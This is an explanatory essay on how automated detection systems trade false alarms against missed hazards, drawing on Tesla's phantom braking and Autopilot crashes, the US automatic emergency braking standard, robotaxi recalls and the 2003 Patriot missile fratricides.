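That recall concerned AEB and resulted from a malfunction. Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent a software update to cars in its early test program for FSD. The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and false emergency braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update had disrupted communication between two of the car's chips when one of them woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could assign negative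 speeds to other vehicles, as if they were approaching.

Within hours Tesla canceled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it switched off the warnings and AEB, restored earlier software, or both. By that evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they tested overnight. On Monday, October 25, they began sending out the corrected software and switched the safety functions back on. Tesla decided on a recall the following day. In its first filing, on October 29, Tesla reported that all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the fix. The final count was 11,728 cars, all repaired by November 12. Tesla had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes.

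Raising the threshold would have suppressed some of these false alarms without correcting the speed estimates that caused them. Switching AEB off was cruder but probably right for a day, because 39 reports in two days from fewer than 12,000 cars is a high rate, and collisions that only AEB could prevent are rare.

Phantom braking produced more than 600 times as many reports as the October fault but no recall. One reason may be that the October fault had a single cause that engineers could find and remove. Phantom braking looks more like the ordinary errors of a detector working as built.

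### The trailer in Florida

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was traveling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer turned across the highway in front of it. The system gave no warning and did not brake. The car passed under the trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found that the weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car. Tesla explained the failure to brake by saying it had been trying to avoid false braking.

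Tesla blamed the trailer's height off the ground and its white side against a bright sky. That might explain why the camera failed, but not why the radar did. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter on June 30, 2016, that radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking, according to the electric-car news site Electrek.

In this account, the radar did pick up an echo, but the software discounted it because it resembled an echo from a harmless object. The fault would then lie in the classification criteria.

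According to NHTSA, the car braked automatically only if its camera and radar both detected the same target. The camera's software had been trained to recognize vehicles mainly from images of their rear ends, so it did not classify the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Even if the radar had not filtered out the trailer, the car probably would not have braked, because the camera also had to detect it.

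Other manufacturers' automatic emergency braking (AEB) was not designed to brake for crossing traffic either. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (NHTSA, 2017) reports that the agency asked a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers, and none had designed AEB through model year 2016 to do so. One reason was the risk of false alarms. An earlier research project had found it hard to balance braking for such crashes against more unwanted activations. NHTSA found no defect and closed the case in January 2017, with the same reservation as in the phantom-braking case nine years later.

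NHTSA also reported that drivers could choose early, medium or late collision warnings, or turn them off, but that Tesla decided when AEB braked, regardless of the warning setting.

Tesla expected the driver to catch whatever the software missed. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph the car would cover about 230 meters in that time, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 80 meters. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation.

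In September 2016, Tesla announced a way to make more use of radar without more false braking. Fortune (2016) reported one of the company's examples: to radar, the bottom of a soda can can look like a large and dangerous object. Overhead signs were harder to handle. According to Tesla's announcement, preserved in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, satellite positioning was not accurate enough in height to show whether a car would pass under an object, and by the time the car was close enough to tell, it was too late to brake.

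Tesla's solution was to test the rule in its customers' cars before letting it apply the brakes. Each car would record where its radar detected stationary objects and compare when it would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add the object and its location to a list of harmless ones. Cars would begin to brake mildly on radar evidence only when the data showed that false braking would be rare.

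The location list adds information, so it can reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold. A trailer crossing the road would not be on the list, but a truck broken down under a listed sign could still be missed, because the software might mistake its echo for the sign's. False alarms are also far easier to measure than misses with this method, because cars constantly pass harmless signs and seldom meet a trailer across the road. In March 2019, another Tesla under partial automation hit a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* is the NTSB's report on the crash.

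### Removing the radar

In May 2021 Tesla began building cars without forward radar, relying on cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk defended the decision, arguing that the cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" and that cars would be safer without it. He conceded that cameras plus high-resolution radar would be better, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes that, and reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

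In signal detection theory, an ideal observer can ignore a second sensor, so adding one cannot make it worse. Musk's argument is about real software, which has to decide what to do when two sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes and misses 10% of hazards. If the car brakes only when both agree, as Tesla's AEB did in 2016, false alarms fall to 0.01% but misses rise to 19%. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, misses fall to 1% but false alarms rise to about 2%. A single camera has error rates between those of the two rules, and its software has no disagreement between sensors to resolve.

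NHTSA found that some of the behavior in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch to cameras in mid-2021. The agency did not explain the connection, but many complaints mention shadows, which suggest an explanation. A shadow can look like an object in a camera image, but it returns no radar echo, so radar could have prevented the braking. Whether it would have depends on how Tesla's software combined the sensors just before the switch, which is not public. The camera software was also new, and it might have improved with time even if Tesla had kept the radar.

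### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Some conditions also block a camera's view of the road but affect radar much less. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, based on four crash reports. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars.

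The suspected defect is in a second detector, the degradation detection system that Tesla introduced when it dropped radar. This system is meant to recognize when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver to take over. Setting its threshold too low would cause alarm fatigue through warnings about harmless haze, while setting it too high would leave drivers relying on the software when the cameras are too impaired to detect hazards.

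NHTSA reported in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reported this as meaning the three would not have happened, a stronger claim than NHTSA's. In the document that opened the new stage, NHTSA added six incidents for analysis. Tesla had told the agency that gaps in its data and labeling kept it from identifying all such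 crashes consistently, so the count may be too low.

In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less forceful by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked why. Tesla's reasons are not public, but the old alert may have appeared so often that it annoyed drivers. The agency also asked about 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over in fog.

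These questions come from a letter that NHTSA sent to Tesla on July 2, 2026, the same day that Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the end of the phantom-braking case. The agency also demanded all the material underlying an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Electrek takes the title as a sign that Tesla's own analysis favored radar, but the document's contents are not public. Tesla's answer was due on August 12. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the closing of the investigation behind the letter.

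### Better detection or a higher threshold

Fewer complaints about phantom braking could mean that Tesla's software became better at telling shadows from cars, or that it now brakes only on stronger evidence. In the second case, it would also miss more real hazards. An owner who notices only that the false braking has stopped can't tell which change occurred. The table compares the two cases for a hypothetical detector, using the standard bell-curve model.

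| | Harmless scenes with false braking | Hazards braked for | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% | 90% | 2.9 |
| After, with only a higher threshold | 0.5% | 64% | 2.9 |
| After, with a better detector | 0.5% | 90% | 3.9 |

False braking falls by 90% in both cases, but in the first the car also fails to brake for more than a third of hazards. Distinguishing the two cases requires counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for the old and new software on the same scenes. Results at several thresholds would be better still, because real evidence seldom follows two normal distributions.

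The size of the drop in complaints is some evidence of real improvement. If the detector in the table cut its false braking a hundredfold through a higher threshold alone, it would brake for only about 36% of hazards. Drivers would notice if cruise control kept speeding toward slower traffic. But complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake falsely. They rose with publicity and may have fallen as it faded, and some owners may have got used to the problem or stopped using the function. The fall probably reflects both better software and less reporting, but the public figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

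The low-visibility crashes do not show that Tesla reduced false braking by accepting more missed hazards, either. The phantom-braking investigation covered two model years and mostly clear highways, while the low-visibility investigation covers every Tesla that has run FSD in the United States. Without a count of miles driven in fog and glare, the nine crashes cannot show whether the miss rate rose or fell. Misses are also harder to see in the data than false alarms. A driver notices at once when the car brakes for nothing, but a driver who brakes in time for a hazard the car missed may have nothing to report.

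NHTSA has asked Tesla for nearly the right data, though only for poor visibility. Request 16 of its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers every FSD update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in such conditions. Tesla must state whether it used "threshold tuning", more training data, better labeling or another method, give the counts of all four outcomes, and describe any increase in misses. Two other requests cover the cut-off points of the degradation detection system and the monthly mileage in each driving mode. Dividing event counts by mileage would give rates, but the mileage would not show how much of the driving took place in fog or glare.

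Outsiders may never see the answers, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat them as confidential business information. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Edward Markey complained of gaps in the agency's data and weak statistics behind Tesla's safety claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deadly crashes in federal filings that November, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them. Tesla does publish collision rates in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval of FSD, broken down by road type, quarter and whether FSD or a person was driving. Each rate combines crashes that follow from false braking with those that follow from missed hazards, so readers cannot tell from a change in the rate which error became rarer.

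## Braking standards and robotaxi recalls: how regulators judge both errors

NHTSA judges failures to brake mainly with track tests that every new model must be able to pass, and needless braking mainly by investigating complaints and crashes afterward. The tests come from Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, adopted in 2024, which will require AEB on new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. The compliance date is September 1, 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 2031. No comparable test exists for the everyday driving software of robotaxis, so the agency has dealt with their errors through recalls.

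### What a car must avoid hitting

Congress ordered the rule in 2021. NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that it would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), automatic emergency braking must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph) when a crash with a vehicle ahead is imminent. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 73 km/h (45 mph). NHTSA tests a narrower range of speeds on a track, where the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

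| Track test | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle ahead braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
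| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | Day and night |
| False activation: steel plate lying in the lane | 80 | Day |
| False activation: empty lane between two stopped cars | 80 | Day |

(One g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s².)

These tests would not cover either of the fatal crashes described earlier. Elaine Herzberg crossed from the left at night, in front of a car going about 70 km/h. The standard tests crossings from the left only in daylight and at up to 60 km/h, although AEB would still have to operate at 70 km/h. The trailer in Florida was side-on to the car as it crossed the road, while the standard's test vehicle always faces the same way as the car.

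A car must also pass every run of an NHTSA test. Suppliers and carmakers wanted five successes in seven runs to be enough, as in the agency's consumer rating program. A car that avoids contact in 90% of runs would pass a five-of-seven rule about 97% of the time. To have the same chance of passing all seven, it would need to avoid contact in about 99.6% of runs. In the bell-curve model, making that improvement only by lowering the threshold would raise a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to about 4%. That is a worst case, because some of the variation between runs comes from the brakes and not from detection. NHTSA said the results varied because no manufacturer had yet designed a system to meet these tests.

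The standard also bars carmakers from fitting a switch that simply turns AEB off, except in police vehicles, so an owner annoyed by false alarms cannot stop them that way. It allows AEB to switch off automatically when another vehicle system would interfere with it, which is similar to Uber's reason for disabling Volvo's braking.

### Two tests for braking at nothing

In one false-activation test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that road crews lay over trenches, which have confused some sensors. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 meters and is 25 mm thick. In the other test, the car drives between two stopped cars 4.5 meters apart. NHTSA runs both tests with and without the driver braking. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's braking produces.

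Consumer Reports wanted the standard to allow no unneeded braking, since passengers notice braking of 0.25 g. NHTSA replied that braking weaker than that is hard to tell apart from wind and tire friction and is unlikely to cause a crash. At the 0.25 g limit, a car loses about 5.5 mph in a second. The braking described in typical complaints about Tesla's phantom braking works out to about 0.15 g to 0.9 g, so AEB that braked like the mildest of those cases would pass.

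If each lighting condition and each version with driver braking counts separately, the standard has 20 set-ups for real hazards, most of them covering a range of speeds, and four for harmless scenes, all at one speed. The general test conditions also exclude much of what causes false alarms on real roads, such as driving under a sign or bridge, toward a low sun, or through rain or fog. The standard also doesn't test an example Honda raised, in which the road curves left and a car parked on the right briefly appears straight ahead.

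A few track runs could not measure a false-alarm rate, even in the scenes they cover. A car that passes 1,000 parked cars, signs and plates a day and brakes needlessly for one in 100,000 would have a false alarm about every 100 days, often enough to be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that, a tester would need about 300,000 passes without a false alarm.

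NHTSA conceded that the two tests were "by no means comprehensive" and kept them as a minimum. Suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any particular test, and said this was why Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating program, has no such tests. The agency also considered making cars record every AEB activation that cut speed by more than 20 km/h. Records from millions of cars would have come much closer to measuring false alarms than the two tests. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA dropped the idea, though it can still demand whatever data manufacturers already collect.

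UN Regulation No. 152 is the AEB rule of an international agreement that the United States has not joined. It has a similar test of driving between stopped cars and adds scenes with curves and turns. Porsche asked NHTSA to use the UN tests. NHTSA agreed that the extra scenes were realistic but did not adopt them. The UN rule is therefore stricter than the American one about false alarms, but it is more lenient about misses because it allows some low-speed contact in its collision tests.

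### The carmakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. They argued that the ban on any contact would cause more needless braking and so more rear-end crashes.

A faster car has to start braking earlier, so its software has to predict further ahead, when more of the apparent collisions would still be avoided without its braking. A car that brakes at 0.9 g must start about 0.6 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle if it is going 40 km/h, and about 1.3 seconds before if it is going 80 km/h. Toyota pointed out that no system can know what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction,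 faster than a human driver behind it could react.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. That would have done little to reduce false alarms, because a car traveling at 80 km/h could have started braking only about 0.02 seconds later, hardly long enough to gather more evidence. The change would mainly have let a car pass if it needed about 40 cm too much road to stop. An earlier Alliance proposal would have helped more. It kept the ban on contact with pedestrians for cars traveling at up to 30 km/h, but allowed faster cars to make contact at up to 25 km/h. With a pedestrian standing in the road, a car traveling at 55 km/h could then have waited to brake until about 0.7 seconds before impact instead of 0.9.

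NHTSA refused to allow any contact. It estimated that permitting low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. Together these equal 4.9% of the expected benefit of pedestrian braking. Permitting contact might still be justified if it prevented enough false alarms, but neither side had an estimate of how many it would prevent.

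In its November 2024 reply to the petitions, NHTSA called the predictions of needless braking "largely speculative". The Alliance's simulation showed what might happen behind a car that stopped suddenly, but gave no evidence that cars would do so more often. The agency's own analysis had assumed that the false-alarm rate would stay the same as in existing cars, which was the point in dispute. NHTSA had a better argument in its estimate that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs. Extra false alarms would have to cancel at least 94% of those benefits before the rule did more harm than good.

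The two sides also disagreed about recalls. The Alliance thought it unfair to treat false alarms as defects if the rule encouraged them. It compared them with injuries from early air bags that inflated with too much force, which NHTSA dealt with by changing the standard. NHTSA answered that false alarms were a failure of a particular design, more like air bag inflators that burst, and that manufacturers must repair unreasonable safety risks whatever caused them. A carmaker will therefore fail the tests if it sets its threshold too high and risk a recall if the threshold is too low, so it can safely avoid both only by improving detection. NHTSA described the rule as "technology-forcing", meaning that it can require performance that most current products do not reach.

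### A lawsuit and a proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued to overturn the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on January 17, 2025 (*Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). Three days later, the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules, and NHTSA postponed the effective date of the small amendments it had made in November 2024. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request. As of April 2026, it had not ruled (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

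On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 1, 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The proposal is open for public comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reads as though the change were settled. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests had found that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light.

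The agency was more optimistic in 2024. One 2023 model, priced below the market average, had avoided contact in all but three test runs, in which it hit a braking vehicle ahead at about 5 km/h or less. The share of tested cars that always avoided a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. These results do not contradict the 2026 ones, which cover different cars and conditions, but they show how much the earlier deadline depended on rapid progress continuing.

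NHTSA has now asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, which neither side could supply in 2024. Safety groups oppose the proposed delay in requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it puzzling when the same government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

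### Robotaxis that braked too readily

Standard No. 127 contains no exemption for driverless cars, but it tests only emergency braking. NHTSA examines whether a robotaxi brakes too readily in ordinary traffic after the fact, mostly using the crash reports it has required from operators since 2021. The agency had proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, under which companies would report and publish more about their driving systems in return for possible exemptions from safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the agency withdrew the plan in June 2026 because few companies were likely to join.

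NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on December 12, 2022, after three crashes that followed hard braking and injured two people. The fleet then had an estimated 242 cars. By the time NHTSA closed the case in August 2024, it had examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found 10 crashes, four of them with injuries. This is about one crash for every 760 hard stops, though some of the stops may have been justified.

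Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed on August 9, covers 1,194 cars running software from before May 14, 2024. Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary but filed one at NHTSA's request. It had already updated the software, and it told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do, according to The Star's *GM's Cruise recalls nearly 1,200 robotaxis to close US probe* (2024). The data behind that comparison are not public, and the result depends on which human braking Cruise counted as unexpected.

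The recalled software could brake when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. This is worse than an ordinary false alarm because braking makes a rear-end collision more likely, even when the software has detected the approaching vehicle correctly. The braking threshold should therefore depend on what is following the car, since a needless stop that does little harm on an empty street can injure someone when a motorcycle is close behind.

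In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two test cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On April 24, in Las Vegas, one car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was speeding up to overtake hit it. On April 28, in San Francisco, another car braked for a collision that its software wrongly predicted, and a motorcycle riding between lanes hit it. Both cars had a safety driver on board. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the fault in the first case could occur when a cyclist was in or near a crosswalk next to the car.

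The Las Vegas car reacted too strongly to a real cyclist, while the San Francisco car predicted a crash that was not going to happen. Zoox put temporary measures in place the day after each crash. It updated its test cars in July and its driverless robotaxis in November, and reported no recurrence of either problem after April 28. Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a defect because the situations were rare and the harm minor, but after further meetings it filed a recall of 258 vehicles on March 13, 2025, "in light of NHTSA's position". Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall required no further repairs and mainly put the fault on public record.

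NHTSA linked Zoox's hard braking to four collisions, three of them with injuries, and closed the case after the company's data showed that the software updates had solved the problem. The closing summary gives no figures for missed hazards, so it is unclear whether the new software also reacts later to cyclists who do ride into the car's path. NHTSA obtained a recall over four collisions in Zoox's fleet of 258 vehicles, but not over thousands of reports of phantom braking in Teslas, which involved no identified collisions. This suggests that NHTSA weighs demonstrated harm more heavily than the number of false alarms.

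### Robotaxis that failed to stop

In October 2023, while NHTSA was investigating Cruise for braking too much, it opened a second case into whether the same cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The case was based on two reported crashes and two public reports of Cruise cars moving into crosswalks where people were walking. That month another vehicle had knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over. Cruise filed a recall of the software on November 7, and NHTSA later closed the case because of the recall. Making the car brake more readily would not have fixed this error, because the car had already stopped before the software moved it again.

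Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its software in June 2024 after a different kind of miss. On May 21, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt. The software had detected the pole but given it a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. The car's map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo corrected both problems in all 672 of its cars.

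In the rule for the best cut-off, the damage score represents how much harm a miss does. The score is useful because a car that treated a plastic bag like a concrete post would stop constantly. But when the score is far too low, better detection does not help, because the software can detect an object with certainty and still not avoid it. Raising the score for poles was an easy choice, because a needless stop at 8 mph in an alley does little harm. In May 2025 Waymo issued another recall, covering the software in 1,212 cars, because the cars could run into gates, chains and similar barriers.

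## Patriot in 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

A needless stop by a robotaxi usually does little harm, but a needless launch by an air-defense battery will probably kill whoever is flying the target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, after the system classified both as incoming missiles. Three airmen died in these fratricides, the military term for mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery that was tracking it. In the same weeks, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended.

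### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers work. The computer calculates the altitude, speed and course of each object the radar follows. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), it uses these values to tell aircraft from missiles, distinguish types of missile and predict where a missile will land. The soldiers see the result as a symbol on a screen. The system can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. A missing answer is only weak evidence of an enemy, because transponders can fail.

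The detailed classification criteria are secret. Whether Patriot fires also depends on the missile's predicted landing point. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that the batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to fall.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic does not change the classification criteria, but a slow or doubtful operator then lets a mistaken shot go ahead instead of letting a real missile through.

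The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and the harm from a mistaken shot would have been small compared with that of a nuclear war. Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace. When the Army introduced it in the 1980s, mainly to defend against aircraft, the Army instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

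That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first engaged Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile falls so fast that people cannot carry out each step of the engagement. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that in both Iraq wars Patriot engaged ballistic missiles fully automatically while operators monitored it. There were warnings in 1991, as the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* mentions a flurry of false Patriot targets early in that war, and Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

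### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and had just begun its descent at about 17,900 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the crew fired in self-defense.

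*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarizes the eight contributory factors listed by a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The first was Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. The Army had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, which made them "very broad". The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria when the aircraft began descending toward the base. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

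Criteria broad enough to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world reduce the risk of missing an unfamiliar one, but they also match more of the paths that ordinary aircraft fly. The low base rate of anti-radiation missile attacks was a reason to use narrower criteria. These missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. On the fourth day of the invasion, nobody could be sure that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground, but such an attack was already much less likely than a friendly aircraft coming in to land.

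Problems with both the battery and the aircraft contributed to the missing IFF reply. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off, deliberately or by accident, contrary to an early rumor among Patriot soldiers that the crew had left it off. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. Mode 1 codes might also have helped, but only if the failure had left the transponder's Mode 1 function working.

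Another factor was the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may open fire. The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it could also fire to defend itself. The board found these rules too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had labeled an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed a crew to fire based on the label alone, without checking that it was correct.

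The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practiced against generic threats, not those specific to Iraq, and had not practiced recognizing false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A pause to confirm the target would probably have saved this aircraft, although the same kind of delay went wrong in Uber's car. Training crews to engage early meant firing before that evidence arrived, but it also left time for a second shot if the first missed. The public summary does not specify how long the crew could safely have waited.

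*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under 10 seconds. It mentions the figure in passing while discussing how little time ballistic missiles allow, and the Tornado was not classified as a ballistic missile. The British figure is probably the better guide to this incident, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. The two figures may also be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the system was ready to fire.

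The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the air traffic, the crew would probably have recognized a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The planners of the return routes had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations or range. Procedures existed for an aircraft with a failed transponder, but a crew could use them only if it knew of the failure, and the board found the written instructions misleading.

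US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, emphasized the Tornado's transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that CENTCOM's investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and that no one was disciplined. Both inquiries found that the crew obeyed its orders, but the British one also treated those orders as part of the cause.

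### The F-16

On March 24, a day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot disabled the battery's radar with a radar-seeking missile, the kind of weapon the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for. Nobody was hurt. In an account copied in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter traveling with a Patriot unit, recalled, "We all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack."

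The pilot's warning was correct that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but the pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi one, a classification error like Patriot's. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing. Waiting to find out more is very dangerous for a pilot who expects a missile within seconds. But it is not publicly known whether the Patriot crew was about to fire, so the lock-on could still have been a false alarm about an imminent missile.

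### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to get a second look at each target without giving up the automatic mode. Hawley explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could classify and select targets automatically but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

This arrangement was in place on the night of April 2, when two Navy F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad passed near Karbala, where the Army expected Iraqi missiles with chemical warheads. Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of the jets. In his last e-mail home, he had named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). CNA (2018), a research organization that studies US military operations, reports that an E-3C radar plane had identified both aircraft as friendly. The Patriot system was tracking them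 as unknown and did not match its tracks with those from the E-3C.

The system then reported a ballistic missile. According to CENTCOM's findings, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported the missile to the battalion's command center, which marked it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected it and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report reinforced the others. Two Patriot missiles were fired, and White was killed.

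The command center had ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer in charge only wanted to prepare to fire and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the order removed the only thing preventing a launch. The second look that commanders wanted therefore depended on one officer remembering the mode of every battery.

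The reports that seemed to confirm each other may have had the same cause. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference and believes nothing was there. The Patriot interceptor, which carries its own radar, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that the batteries were so close together that each picked up echoes of the others' radar signals. In that case, the two errors were not independent, so a second battery's agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

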